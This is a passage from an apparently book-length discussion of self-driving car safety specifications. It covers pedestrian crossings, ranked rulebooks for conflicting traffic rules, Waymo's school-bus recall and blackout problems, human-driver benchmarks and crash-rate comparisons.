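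Pedestrians must base most crossing decisions on how a car moves, a cue that a self-driving car can also give, because they usually can't see whether a driver is looking at them. *Eye Contact Between Pedestrians and Drivers* (AlAdawy, Glazer and colleagues, 2019) found that more than 90 per cent of people could not tell where a driver was looking from 15 metres away, a distance that a car travelling at 50 km/h covers in just over a second. Many people still believe that they settle these encounters by eye contact, and Polizeirevier Horn recommends it to both drivers and pedestrians. Eye contact does seem to influence drivers. *A Pedestrian's Stare and Drivers' Stopping Behavior* (Guéguen, Meineri and Eyssartier, 2015), a French field experiment, found that drivers stopped more often for someone who stared at them.

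*Ghost Driver* (Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues, 2016) tested how people react to an apparently empty car. The researchers hid a driver inside a costume that looked like a car seat and drove past people at a crosswalk and a traffic circle. Most of the 67 participants managed the encounter smoothly, but they had trouble when the car moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to cross.

Human drivers do the same thing when they creep forward to hurry someone along or claim the next gap. At a busy crossing, creeping a little may be the only way to show that the car is waiting to go. But the specification should forbid it while anyone is on the zebra crossing or about to step onto it, because people can reasonably assume that a stationary car is waiting for them.

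### The game of chicken

If self-driving cars always stop, pedestrians may learn to walk out in front of them. Millard-Ball (2018) argued this in *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* using game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide. He compared a crossing to the game of chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the one who swerves loses. The pedestrian and the driver each want to go first, and a crash is the worst outcome for both, though much worse for the pedestrian.

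Suppose that being hit is 100,000 times as bad for a pedestrian as letting the car go first. By the same calculation as before, she should step out only if she believes the chance that the car won't stop is below about one in 100,000. Pedestrians can rarely be that sure of a human driver, who may be drunk or looking at a phone, but they might be that sure of a self-driving car. They could then cross wherever they liked, and people in self-driving cars would travel slowly through busy districts. Millard-Ball also saw a possible benefit, because this might encourage cities to develop neighbourhoods designed around walking.

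In *When Should the Chicken Cross the Road?*, Fox, Camara, Markkula and colleagues (2018) modelled the encounter as a game called "sequential chicken", in which two road users approach the same point. At each turn, both choose at the same time whether to move quickly or slowly, and each can judge the other's intentions only from their position. The researchers found that the best strategy for both must include some chance of a collision. If one would never risk a crash, the other can go first every time.

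This result conflicts with every safety specification described so far, because no regulator would approve a car that occasionally hit people to maintain its reputation. But the result depends on position being the only signal. The researchers suggest that other signals could reduce the risk. Sounding the horn or occasionally fining pedestrians could also discourage them from stepping out, without endangering anyone.

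The prediction that people will exploit self-driving cars rests on several premises, some of them weak:

- Pedestrians can tell that nobody is driving. This is easy with a robotaxi covered in sensors, but will be harder if private cars look ordinary.
- The car can stop. On a dry road at 50 km/h, someone who steps out 15 metres ahead is still in serious danger, whatever the software would prefer.
- No human driver will come along behind it or from the other direction. On a two-way street, a pedestrian has to cross the oncoming lane too.
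- Nothing but fear of a collision restrains people. In practice, many wait out of habit or politeness, or because they are holding a child's hand.

*Ghost Driver* gives some evidence that pedestrians won't suddenly change their behaviour, since most people treated the empty-looking car much like any other. But they encountered it only once, and the argument is about what people learn after hundreds of encounters. Some people have already obstructed self-driving cars on purpose. In September 2024, two men in San Francisco stood in front of a Waymo car to ask the passenger for her phone number. The men evidently trusted the car not to run them over, though one incident can't show how common this will become.

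### How robotaxis behave at crossings

In *The Washington Post* in December 2024, San Francisco columnist Geoffrey Fowler reported testing whether Waymo cars always stop for pedestrians at a marked crosswalk. He took a step off the kerb as cars approached, more than 20 times in all, and they stopped about three times in ten. He varied how he stood and whether he was alone, but couldn't work out what made the difference. He could make a car stop by darting into the road, which pedestrians shouldn't have to do at a crosswalk.

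Waymo answered that its cars look for signs that a pedestrian intends to cross, such as forward movement, and also consider the speed and distance of other vehicles. It said a car might not stop if cars in the next lane weren't yielding. Fowler objected that a company's prediction of his behaviour should not override a law meant to protect him.

The crossing laws differ on the situation he tested. In Britain, drivers would have had to give way because he had moved onto the crossing. In Hong Kong, he would have been giving the recommended signal. In California, Waymo could argue that a person standing still with one foot on the road is not "crossing", though it would still owe him due care. A car that relies on a pedestrian's forward movement to decide whether to yield also performs worst with cautious people, who step out and then wait to make sure it is stopping.

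If the cars stopped 6 times in 20, the true rate at that crosswalk could be anywhere from about 12 to 54 per cent. The observed rate looks similar to the rate for human drivers in Las Vegas, but the street and method were different, and Fowler didn't run a matched count of human drivers. He wanted to cross every time, so his test could detect only failures to yield. A fair test would also count how often the cars stop for people who stand at the kerb with no intention of crossing.

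Waymo has since moved further towards local driving habits in general. In 2025, its managers told reporters that they had made the cars more assertive because very passive ones disrupted traffic. Passive cars may well do so when merging or taking turns at a junction, but at a crosswalk, a more assertive car makes pedestrians wait.

### The law or local custom

The best argument for following local custom at crossings is that stopping can endanger pedestrians on roads with several lanes. If a self-driving car stops and the pedestrian starts to cross, the driver in the next lane may not see her behind the stopped car. California forbids drivers to pass a vehicle that has stopped for a pedestrian, and Germany forbids overtaking at zebra crossings, but some drivers do it anyway. So Waymo may be protecting the pedestrian when it considers whether other cars are yielding. Stopping where nobody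 expects it also increases the risk that the driver behind will hit the self-driving car.

These arguments are weaker than they seem. The example street has one lane in each direction, so the self-driving car can't hide another car travelling the same way in the next lane. The driver behind must keep a safe distance, and has more time to react if the self-driving car slows early. On a street with several lanes, the car could stop well short of the crosswalk so that the pedestrian and other drivers can see each other better.

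Phil Koopman, a Carnegie Mellon researcher who works on self-driving car safety, told Fowler that Waymo's cars should conspicuously stop for people standing in a marked crosswalk because this might encourage human drivers to do the same, though nobody has shown that it would. But a company with thousands of cars influences what is normal on a city's streets in a way that no single driver does. If its cars follow a custom of not yielding, they strengthen it, and the next team to collect data will find even more drivers failing to yield.

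Custom can also favour pedestrians more than the law does. On many residential streets, drivers let people cross between junctions although the law doesn't require it, and a car that always took priority there would be unpleasant, even if lawful. A reasonable specification would therefore have the car use custom to predict what other people will do and to yield more often than the law requires, but never less often. This would make journeys slower in cities where drivers rarely stop, and passengers would notice the delay before anyone noticed the benefit.

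## When traffic rules conflict or do not fit

Suppose a solid line separates the two lanes of the example street, and a lorry stops to unload. A car can pass the lorry only by crossing the line. A self-driving car that treats the ban on crossing as absolute has to wait until the lorry leaves, and so does everyone behind it. Most human drivers would check for oncoming traffic and go round.

Some traffic laws include exceptions for cases where rules conflict. Britain's Highway Code lets drivers cross a solid centre line to pass a stationary vehicle if that is necessary and safe. A developer can add such an exception to the rule's premise, as Esterle and colleagues did with the StVO, but only for conflicts that somebody has thought of. For other conflicts, the car needs a general way to decide which rule to break and by how much.

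### Why adding up penalties can go wrong

One way to handle conflicting rules is to give each fault in a planned path penalty points and choose the path with the lowest total. Suppose the software adds 10 points for each metre of missing clearance between the car and a pedestrian, and 1 point for each second of strong sideways pull on the passengers. A path that leaves full clearance but pulls the passengers sideways for four seconds scores 4 points. A smoother path that passes the pedestrian 30 centimetres too close scores 3. The car takes the smoother path, which gives the pedestrian too little clearance in order to keep the passengers comfortable.

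At 100 points per metre, the car would choose the wider path. It might still pass someone 3 centimetres too close for the sake of a smoother ride, but that would hardly matter. With large enough weights, a weighted sum gives nearly the same results as a strict order of priority. But it is hard to know whether the weights are large enough for every situation, especially if the software has learned them from data.

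### Ranked rules

In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) proposed ranking the rules instead. They worked at nuTonomy, a company that used the method in its self-driving cars. A rulebook is a set of rules with an order of priority. Each rule gives every possible outcome a violation score, which is zero if the car complies fully and higher for more serious violations. For a speed limit, the score could be the number of seconds the car spends above the limit. For a collision with a person, it could be the kinetic energy transferred to her body. If the car can't avoid breaking a rule, it should break it as little as possible.

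The order may be partial, which means that some pairs of rules have no ranking between them. Outcome $x$ is at least as good as outcome $y$ if, for every rule that $x$ violates more than $y$ does, there is a higher-ranked rule that $x$ violates less:

$$x \lesssim y \iff \text{for every } r \text{ with } r(x) > r(y), \text{ some } r' > r \text{ has } r'(x) < r'(y)$$

If the order is complete and has no ties, the software compares the scores on the top rule first and moves to the next rule only if those scores are equal, as in alphabetical order.

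Suppose the lorry's driver is standing in the road beside it, and a passing car should leave him 1.5 metres of space. Nobody is coming the other way. The table compares three trajectories (planned paths with their timing).

| Trajectory | Clearance missing | Time across the line | Speed above the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: close, at 30 km/h | 0.8 m | 6.0 s | 0 |
| B: wide, at 30 km/h | 0 | 7.2 s | 0 |
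| C: wide, at 60 km/h | 0 | 3.6 s | 10 km/h |

If clearance to pedestrians ranks above the other two rules, B and C both beat A, whatever their other scores. If lane keeping and the speed limit are not ranked against each other, B and C are incomparable, because B is worse on lane keeping and C is worse on speed. A developer who ranks the speed limit above lane keeping gets B, while one who ranks lane keeping higher gets C, in which the car speeds past a man standing in the road so that it spends less time across a line. With a weighted sum of one point per metre, second and km/h, A would win with the lowest total, 6.8 points, against 7.2 for B and 13.6 for C.

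The developer can also correct the preference for C without reordering the rules, by requiring more clearance at higher speeds. If the car must leave 2.5 metres at 60 km/h, C is a metre short and comes last. B then wins whichever way the developer ranks the two lower rules. A sensible result therefore depends on how the developer defines the scores as well as on the ranking.

Waiting behind the lorry also scores zero on all three rules, so the car would choose it over any way of passing and stay stuck. The rulebook therefore needs a fourth rule, against staying blocked. In a similar example, Censi and colleagues put this rule at the top, above keeping clear of the obstacle. That ranking may be acceptable for a parked vehicle, but if the obstacle is a person, the car would squeeze past them. On the example street, the rule should rank below clearance to pedestrians and above lane keeping.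 It also needs a definition of "blocked" that excludes ordinary queues, or the car will drive round traffic waiting at a red light.

Censi and colleagues tested two rankings of driving rules with the planning software of a Renault Zoe research car. When clearance ranked above lane keeping, the planned path crossed the lane boundary to give a stationary vehicle enough room. With the ranking reversed, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close to the vehicle.

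### Who decides the order

The cars that nuTonomy was developing used about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that complete coverage of the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals. Two hundred rules make 19,900 pairs, too many to rank one at a time. They suggested sorting the rules into about a dozen priority groups, which leaves about 66 pairs of groups to rank.

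Under one proposal, national or global regulations would set the priorities that concern safety and liability after a public debate, because engineers should not make these choices alone. Manufacturers could then settle the rest. A country could also add local rules to a shared international rulebook. A new rule with the lowest priority only breaks ties, but one inserted higher up can reverse earlier results, so the developer has to recheck the car's behaviour.

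One of their own experiments shows why engineers should not decide alone. The planning software was given a scenario in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at only 3.5 metres per second squared, so a collision was unavoidable. If all collisions counted equally, the best path was to swerve into the opposite lane, where the car had more room to brake and would hit the other vehicle at a lower speed. If collisions that were the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, the best path was to stay in its lane and hit, at a higher speed, the vehicle coming the wrong way.

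The second order puts avoiding blame above reducing harm. Under it, a car could hit a pedestrian who had stepped out against a red light rather than swerve into a parked car. To prevent that, a rule against injuring people has to rank above the rules on both kinds of collision. Censi and colleagues put human safety at the top and say the order of the groups below it is open for discussion.

### Asking people which driving is reasonable

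A developer or regulator can test a proposed order of rules by asking people to judge examples. Helou, Dusi and colleagues (2021), in *The Reasonable Crowd*, showed pairs of simulated videos to 65 people with at least 20,000 miles of driving experience in North America. In each pair, a car drove through the same scene in two ways, and participants chose the more reasonable way. They made 40,560 choices about 1,682 pairs. Most of the researchers worked at Motional, nuTonomy's successor, so they were partly testing their own company's method.

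They compared these choices with a rulebook of 14 rules, which experts had written without access to the data, and with programs trained on the choices. The table shows how often each agreed with the crowd's overall preference.

| Method | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Rulebook, where it could compare the two videos | 78.9% |
| Rulebook, with a small decision tree for the other pairs | 78.4% |
| Logistic regression (a weighted sum with learned weights) | 79.1% |
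| Random forest (a vote among many decision trees) | 82.3% |
| Median participant | 84.1% |

Without using the data, the rulebook did about as well as the learned weighted sum, but neither did very well. Even on pairs where more than nine in ten participants agreed, the rulebook with the decision tree got about one in eight wrong.

Some of the learned programs' mistakes were more serious. In one pair, the car hit either a pedestrian or another vehicle. Both the logistic regression and the random forest ranked hitting the pedestrian as better, although 29 of 34 participants chose the opposite. About 14 per cent of the pairs contained collisions, so the mistake wasn't simply due to an absence of crash examples. The rulebook prevents this mistake because its top rule forbids hitting pedestrians and cyclists.

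But a strict ranking can also be unreasonable. In another pair of videos, the car either passed far too close to a vehicle on its right or went slightly onto the wrong side of the road. The rulebook ranked the close pass as better because it put driving on the correct side above keeping a safe distance from the vehicle. All 14 participants chose the video in which the car went slightly onto the wrong side. Helou and colleagues suggest ignoring a violation of a higher-ranked rule when the violation is below a threshold learned from data.

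The threshold should apply to each trajectory's own score. If the software instead ignored small differences between trajectories, the ranking could be circular. Suppose it ignores differences in clearance of less than 10 centimetres, and three paths fall short of the required clearance by 0, 8 and 16 centimetres, with the paths that leave less clearance spending less time across the line. The second path then beats the first and the third beats the second, because each 8-centimetre difference is ignored, but the first beats the third because they differ by 16 centimetres.

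When participants preferred a car that yielded to pedestrians at a crosswalk, the researchers also noticed that the rulebook had no rule about this. The simulation had only sunny weather, no traffic lights or stop signs, and other road users who didn't react to the car. The driving requirement also excluded people who only walk or cycle, who might want more clearance than drivers think reasonable.

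### The school buses

In autumn 2025, some Waymo cars on public roads moved when they should have stayed stopped for a school bus, because their software ranked two sensible rules wrongly. One rule was to stay stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm. The other was to avoid obstructing priority vehicles, which include school buses. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the software sometimes determined that a car waiting for a bus might be in the way of that bus or another priority vehicle. It then moved the car on while children could still be crossing.

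The cars already had the feature for not obstructing priority vehicles, but Waymo said the problem appeared only with a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour. The wrong ranking may have done no harm for a long time because the two rules seldom conflicted, and the new predictions may then have made the software detect an obstruction much more often. Testing the prediction software on its own would probably not have revealed this. Testers could look for such faults by feeding the planner false predictions, such as that the bus is about to leave, and checking that the car stays put.

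Waymo identified the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then passed the bus. Police issued 12 citations related to this behaviour between 25 September and 14 November, but nobody was hit. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo installed a fix on all 3,067 affected vehicles so that staying stopped for the bus would take priority.

The corrected ranking did not stop the violations. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses* reported at least four more in Austin after the update. A ranking can help only if the software has correct information, and in one of the later cases it acted on incorrect information from a person.

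At about 7.55 am on 12 January 2026, a school bus stopped on East Oltorf Street in Austin with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that the car then sent a remote worker in Novi, Michigan, the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still extended. Five human drivers also passed the bus, four of them before the Waymo car did.

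The car's first response was correct, and on this preliminary account it was the human advice that failed. The NTSB has not yet determined the probable cause, which could include what the worker was able to see. But the specification also allowed one wrong word to cancel a correct stop. Suppose that the software was 90 per cent sure the signals were active and that remote workers answer such questions correctly 95 per cent of the time. After a "No", the probability that the signals were active would still be

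$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.05}{0.9 \times 0.05 + 0.1 \times 0.95} \approx 32\%$$

That is far too high a chance of driving past a bus loading children. If a second worker independently answered "No", the chance would fall to about 2 per cent. A cautious specification could therefore let one worker keep a car stopped but require two to send it past a possible school bus. It could also make the car wait until the bus left, since most stops are short.

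US Senator Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to investigate remote assistance because companies' standards and qualifications for remote workers vary widely. In *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) proposed that regulators know which actions a remote worker can authorise and how the company records them. The Austin case suggests that a remote worker's answer to a factual question needs the same control as a command, because it can have the same effect.

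### The San Francisco blackout

Asking two people instead of one would also give the remote staff more work, and they had already fallen behind in San Francisco three weeks before the Austin case. On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses in the city, and many traffic lights went dark. Fortune (2025) reports that some Waymo cars stopped at the junctions with their hazard lights blinking, while others stopped in the middle, where drivers had to swerve round them.

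Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that its cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where every driver stops and then takes a turn. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage. But they sometimes sent a request to a remote worker to confirm their choice first, and so many requests came at once that a backlog built up. By Waymo's account, the failure was that the remote workers' answers came too late. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reports that the outage also knocked out cellular networks, which might have prevented some cars from getting an answer at all.

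A small shortage of staff can produce a long wait. If 20 workers each need 30 seconds per request, they can answer 40 a minute. If the cars send 50 a minute, the backlog grows by 10 a minute and reaches 600 after an hour, so the next car waits 15 minutes. Waymo has not published the real figures. Some robotaxis were also blocking others, so staff might have had to free them in a particular order, according to an analysis by Stanford's Center for Internet and Society. That is difficult if the system handles each car separately.

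Waymo had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution when it had fewer cars. One car hesitating at a dark traffic light is a small nuisance, but a power cut makes much of the fleet hesitate at once. The company paused its service and said it would give the cars information about regional outages so that they could cross more decisively. The specification should also cover what a car does if nobody answers its request. Before entering the junction, the car can wait at the edge of the road. Once it is in the middle, continuing carefully out of the junction is usually safer than stopping there, so the car should resolve any uncertainty before it enters.

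### Emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA (2026) wrote to the developers of driverless systems about cars that had driven into active emergency scenes or blocked ambulances and firefighters. Others had failed to recognise or respond to flashing lights, flares, smoke, fire and traffic cones. Jonathan Morrison, the agency's head, called this a "functional insufficiency" and said emergency scenes are not rare "edge cases". The letter names no company, but The Next Web's *NHTSA demands autonomous vehicle companies fix first responder interference* says the details point towards Waymo, which has the largest American fleet.

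Morrison is right about frequency, at least for a large fleet. If one trip in 10,000 passed an emergency scene, a fleet making 100,000 trips a day would pass ten a day.

"Functional insufficiency" is also a term in ISO 21448, and covers both a gap in the specification and a system that performs too poorly to meet it. It is unclear from the letter which applied in each case, and the remedies differ. If a car fails to recognise flares or smoke, as in the Zoox recall, the problem is perception. If it recognises a fire engine and still stays in its way, either it has no rule for making room or another rule takes priority. Waymo's report to NHTSA on the freeway construction zones left the same two possibilities open.

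The duty to make way is hard to rank because a car may have to do something normally forbidden to let an ambulance through. If an ambulance comes up behind a car waiting at a red light, the car may have to move past the stop line, so making way ranks above obeying the red light. Avoiding collisions and keeping clear of pedestrians rank higher still, because the car should not drive into cross traffic or towards someone on the crossing. But the school-bus recall arose from a similar rule, which made cars move out of the way when they should have stayed where they were. A developer who responds to NHTSA's letter by ranking "make way" higher everywhere could reintroduce that fault.

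A car stopped for a school bus should stay there if the only vehicle it obstructs is the bus. If an ambulance is also behind it, the car could pull over to the side without passing the bus. No fixed ranking of "bus" and "priority vehicle" gives both results, so the rules have to refer to what the car is obstructing and where it would move.

Tsipursky wants American performance standards to cover such conflicts. Manufacturers would identify situations where ordinary rules may clash with emergency directions or people's safety, and show what their cars do in each. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers* says the agency has begun developing performance standards for self-driving cars, which by law must be objective. Testers could objectively assess how a car handles these conflicts without seeing its software. They could place an ambulance behind the car at a red light and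 measure how long the car takes to make room, then repeat the test with a stopped school bus ahead and fail the car if it passes the bus.

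## Judging the result: human drivers, crash rates and traffic violations

The ambulance test needs a pass mark, such as the number of seconds the car may take to make room. Lawmakers rarely set one. Many instead require the car to drive at least as well as a careful and competent human driver, and leave others to work out what such a driver would do.

### The careful and competent driver

In Britain, section 2 of the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, *Statement of safety principles*, requires the government to write principles for judging whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", and to make British roads safer than they would be without these vehicles.

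These ten principles are still a draft. The Department for Transport published them on 17 June 2026 in a consultation paper, *Automated vehicles* (2026). According to BIBA (2026), the British insurance brokers' association, the consultation was to close on 9 September, and the final statement should go to Parliament in 2027. Under the draft, a self-driving car should, for example, "adapt driving to road and weather conditions" and "interact safely with all road users". The principles cover most of what a safety specification has to cover, but they include no numbers.

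The Department for Transport considered a numerical target, such as a given percentage fewer collisions than human drivers, and left it out. British trials are too small to show whether a car meets such a target, and crash figures become available only after the government must decide whether to authorise the car. Police records are also unreliable in some areas. Assessors would therefore look at how the car behaves. The department chose a standard "equivalent to" careful and competent drivers because nobody has defined a higher one, and because it did not want to go beyond the UN's requirements. When the previous government proposed the same standard, 56 per cent of respondents supported it and 39 per cent opposed it, some because they wanted a higher one.

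Two agencies have tried to make the phrase "careful and competent" testable. The British body that runs driving tests has worked with a vehicle approval authority to adapt its examiners' assessment framework for self-driving cars. The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, defines a careful and competent driver as someone good enough to enter training as a driving examiner, a standard far above that of the average driver.

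The UN regulation on automated driving systems uses the same idea. The draft that the Department for Transport quotes requires safety "at least equivalent to that of a competent and careful human driver". The UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The drafting history on GlobalAutoRegs lists it as number 185. It is not yet in force, and countries can object until the end of January 2027. Manufacturers will have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the system poses no unreasonable risk. They will also have to keep monitoring and reporting the cars' performance after deployment, according to UN News.

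### Three human drivers and one child

"As safe as a human driver" can refer to at least three kinds of driver. The average driver represents everyone on the road, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. The attentive driver always watches the road and reacts promptly. The legally reasonable driver also takes the precautions a court would expect, which may include slowing down before anything goes wrong.

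Suppose a child steps out from behind the parked van on the example street, 20 metres ahead of a car. The road is dry, and every car brakes at 7 metres per second squared. The speeds and response times below are illustrative.

| Driver | Speed | Response time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 50 km/h | 1.5 s | Hits the child at 50 km/h |
| Attentive | 50 km/h | 1.0 s | Hits the child at 37 km/h |
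| Legally reasonable | 30 km/h | 1.0 s | Stops after 13 m |
| Self-driving car | 50 km/h | 0.5 s | Hits the child at 11 km/h |

The self-driving car does much better than the average driver and the attentive driver, but worse than the third driver, who reacts half as fast but doesn't hit the child. She could have approached at 40 km/h and still stopped in time.

That verdict depends on whether the law required her to slow down for the van, which a court might decide differently depending on the time and place. The other two comparisons avoid this question because they assume the human driver approaches at the same speed as the self-driving car. This makes them easier to calculate, but it leaves out the choice of approach speed, which is the part of careful driving that matters most for pedestrians hidden from view.

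UN Regulation No. 157, on automated lane keeping, specifies how quickly a competent and careful driver responds when another car cuts in. The driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then reaches a full braking rate of about 7.6 metres per second squared within 0.6 seconds. Testers can use these values to distinguish crashes the system must avoid from crashes it is allowed to have. But the values describe a motorway driver responding to a car, and they cover only the response after the danger appears.

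### Waymo's attentive driver

Waymo used its model of the second kind of driver, called NIEON (non-impaired, eyes always on the conflict), to estimate that an attentive human would have hit the child in Santa Monica at about 14 mph.

Most studies of reaction time use a laboratory signal, such as a light that turns red at a known moment. On a real road, a driver who sees a car drifting towards a junction has no single moment at which she should react, because the car might still stop. *Modeling road user response timing in naturalistic traffic conditions*, a Waymo paper by Engström, Liu and colleagues (2024), therefore starts from what the driver expects. She assumes that the other car will give way, and evidence against this builds up as it fails to slow, until the conflict is unmistakable. The longer the evidence takes to build up, the longer the model's driver takes to respond, so she responds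 faster to someone who leaps into the road than to someone who drifts into it. She then brakes or steers as people do in emergencies.

The researchers fitted the response times to real crashes and near-crashes from SHRP 2, a large American study that put cameras and sensors in volunteers' cars. This is a better basis than laboratory reactions because the drivers did not know anything was about to happen. Someone must still judge when the surprise begins. In the Santa Monica case, a human response about 0.3 seconds earlier is enough to reduce the impact speed from 14 mph to 6 mph. Waymo's public statement gave the impact speeds but not the timing behind them.

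In *Collision Avoidance Effectiveness of an Automated Driving System Using a Human Driver Behavior Reference Model in Reconstructed Fatal Collisions*, Scanlon, Kusano and colleagues (2022), also at Waymo, ran the model through reconstructions of 16 fatal crashes. The model's driver avoided 10 of them and Waymo's software avoided 12. By the model's estimate, a human who was always alert would have prevented most of these crashes, so NIEON is a demanding benchmark for reactions. The software's two-crash lead is too small to show much. The reconstructions also don't test whether the model behaves like a person, because nobody knows what an alert driver would have done in those 16 cases.

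NIEON sets a higher standard of attention than any real driver meets, because nobody watches the road every second, but it sets no standard for approach speed. A company that measured its cars only against NIEON could let them pass every school at the speed limit and still report excellent results.

### How many miles it takes

Counting crashes on real roads avoids having to model how people behave. But Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues explain in the RSS paper that deaths are too rare for this to work well. They put the human fatality rate at about one death per million hours of driving, or 30 million miles at 30 mph. They assume society will accept self-driving cars only if they are a thousand times safer, with one death per billion hours, or 30 billion miles.

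If the true rate is $p$ deaths per hour, the chance of driving $n$ hours without a death is

$$P(\text{no deaths}) = e^{-pn}$$

A fleet exactly as dangerous as human drivers therefore has a 37 per cent chance of completing its first 30 million miles without killing anyone. Over three times that distance, the chance falls to 5 per cent. A record without deaths therefore starts to be useful evidence at on the order of 30 million miles, and becomes firm evidence at about 90 million. For the stricter target, the corresponding distances are 30 billion and 90 billion miles.

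A fleet of 4,000 cars that each drive 150 miles a day covers 30 million miles in 50 days, so a comparison with human drivers is feasible. Covering 30 billion miles would take the same fleet 137 years.

Every change to the planning software makes the miles already driven weaker evidence of safety, because the new version may handle some situations worse than the old one. The school-bus violations appeared after a routine software release, although the cars had already driven tens of millions of miles. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues don't think simulation solves the problem, since first showing that the simulated road users behave like real ones takes just as much data. Discarding the old miles entirely seems too strict, because most of a car's behaviour survives an update, but there is no agreed way to calculate how much they should count.

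Researchers can get results sooner by counting events more common than deaths. Human drivers have an injury crash about once every 670,000 miles on the city streets where Waymo operates, so 50 million miles is enough for a meaningful comparison.

### What the crash comparisons show

Waymo's own peer-reviewed comparison covers 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. The Department for Transport summarises the results as 85 per cent fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers, 92 per cent fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, and 82 per cent fewer with cyclists. Waymo has since raised the serious-injury figure to 95 per cent, according to Potter (2026), in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*. A separate study, using Waymo's data, found 92 per cent fewer insurance claims for bodily injury over 25.3 million miles.

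The most useful outside check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers. Its preprint *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) compares Waymo's first 50 million driverless miles, up to December 2024, with 222 billion miles driven by humans in the same cities. It excludes freeways, where Waymo's driverless cars did not yet operate.

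Comparing Waymo's crash rate with that of human drivers first requires deciding what counts as a crash. Self-driving car companies had to report almost any contact to the federal regulator, even a scrape, but more than half of human drivers' crashes are never reported to the police. Waymo's driverless cars had 372 reported crashes in the sample, or 7.4 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles, so Waymo's raw rate is almost twice as high.

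Waymo's researchers correct for this by adding an estimate of unreported crashes to the human total. Teoh and colleagues instead adjusted the self-driving total. They read every report and counted only the crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police, including any they were unsure about. That left 64 of the 372.

| Type of crash | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Humans, per million miles | Ratio (95% confidence interval) |
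|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | 0.32 (0.25–0.40) |
| Someone injured, nobody killed | 14 | 0.28 | 1.49 | 0.19 (0.11–0.32) |
| Hit from behind | 13 | 0.26 | 0.43 | 0.60 (0.35–1.03) |
| Pedestrian hit | 1 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.24 (0.03–1.69) |
| Cyclist involved | 3 | 0.06 | 0.05 | 1.19 (0.38–3.69) |

A ratio below 1 means Waymo had fewer crashes per mile. The confidence interval is the range of true ratios that fit the data reasonably well. If it includes 1, the study has not shown a difference.

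The first two rows are strong evidence. Waymo had 68 per cent fewer crashes overall, and the low end of the interval is still 60 per cent. Its crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix but only 35 per cent lower in San Francisco, the densest of the four cities, where it had 25 crashes against about 38 expected. Allowing for chance, the San Francisco reduction could be anywhere from about 4 to 58 per cent. The reduction in injury crashes there was much larger, at 76 per cent.

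The evidence on pedestrians is weak. At the human rate, Waymo would have hit about four pedestrians in crashes worth reporting, and it hit one. A fleet no safer than human drivers would do at least that well about 8 per cent of the time. At the same rates, 100 million miles would probably show a real difference, because Waymo would hit two pedestrians where human drivers would hit eight. Waymo's mileage has grown fast since 2024, so someone could soon repeat the comparison, but Teoh and colleagues warn that reading every report by hand can't continue as fleets expand.

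Nobody died in these 64 crashes, but that is weak evidence that the fleet has fewer fatal crashes than human drivers. The human drivers in the study had a fatal crash about once every 45 million miles, so an equally dangerous fleet would have had a one-in-three chance of having no fatal crashes over the same distance.

Part of the reduction in injuries is unrelated to driving, because the Waymo car was empty in 31 of the 64 crashes and there were fewer people to hurt. The comparison also omits injuries that happen without a crash. Engadget cites a TechCrunch report that sudden stops and other mistakes by Waymo and Zoox cars caused dozens of injuries, including whiplash, to test drivers last year.

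The human baseline here is the average of all drivers, including drunk and distracted ones. Teoh and colleagues say that a crash rate below this baseline doesn't make a self-driving car "safe". Waymo's overall crash rate is about a third of the average, or two-fifths at the cautious end of the interval, so it would still be lower than that of any group of human drivers who crash more often than that. Many careful drivers probably do, but no one has measured the crash rate of drivers who meet the British standard. The British draft would require human comparison data to come from similar places and from drivers who are unimpaired, undistracted and obey traffic rules. The IIHS study would not meet that requirement.

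None of this applies to other companies. Most of them don't publish how far their cars drive, so nobody can calculate their crash rates. Land Line's *California to Waymo* (2026) reports that Waymo cars were in 536 of the 572 self-driving crashes recorded in California in 2026 up to 19 November. Without mileage, this count mainly reflects Waymo having by far the largest fleet. Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) found that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in 2025 while its crash rate per mile was falling.

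### California's notices of noncompliance

Crash data are of little use for judging a car that makes an illegal turn without hitting anyone. Police normally deal with such driving, but until recently California officers could do almost nothing when a driverless car broke the law, because they could only ticket a licensed person for a moving violation. In San Bruno, police saw a Waymo car make an illegal U-turn in front of them but couldn't issue a ticket because the car had no driver.

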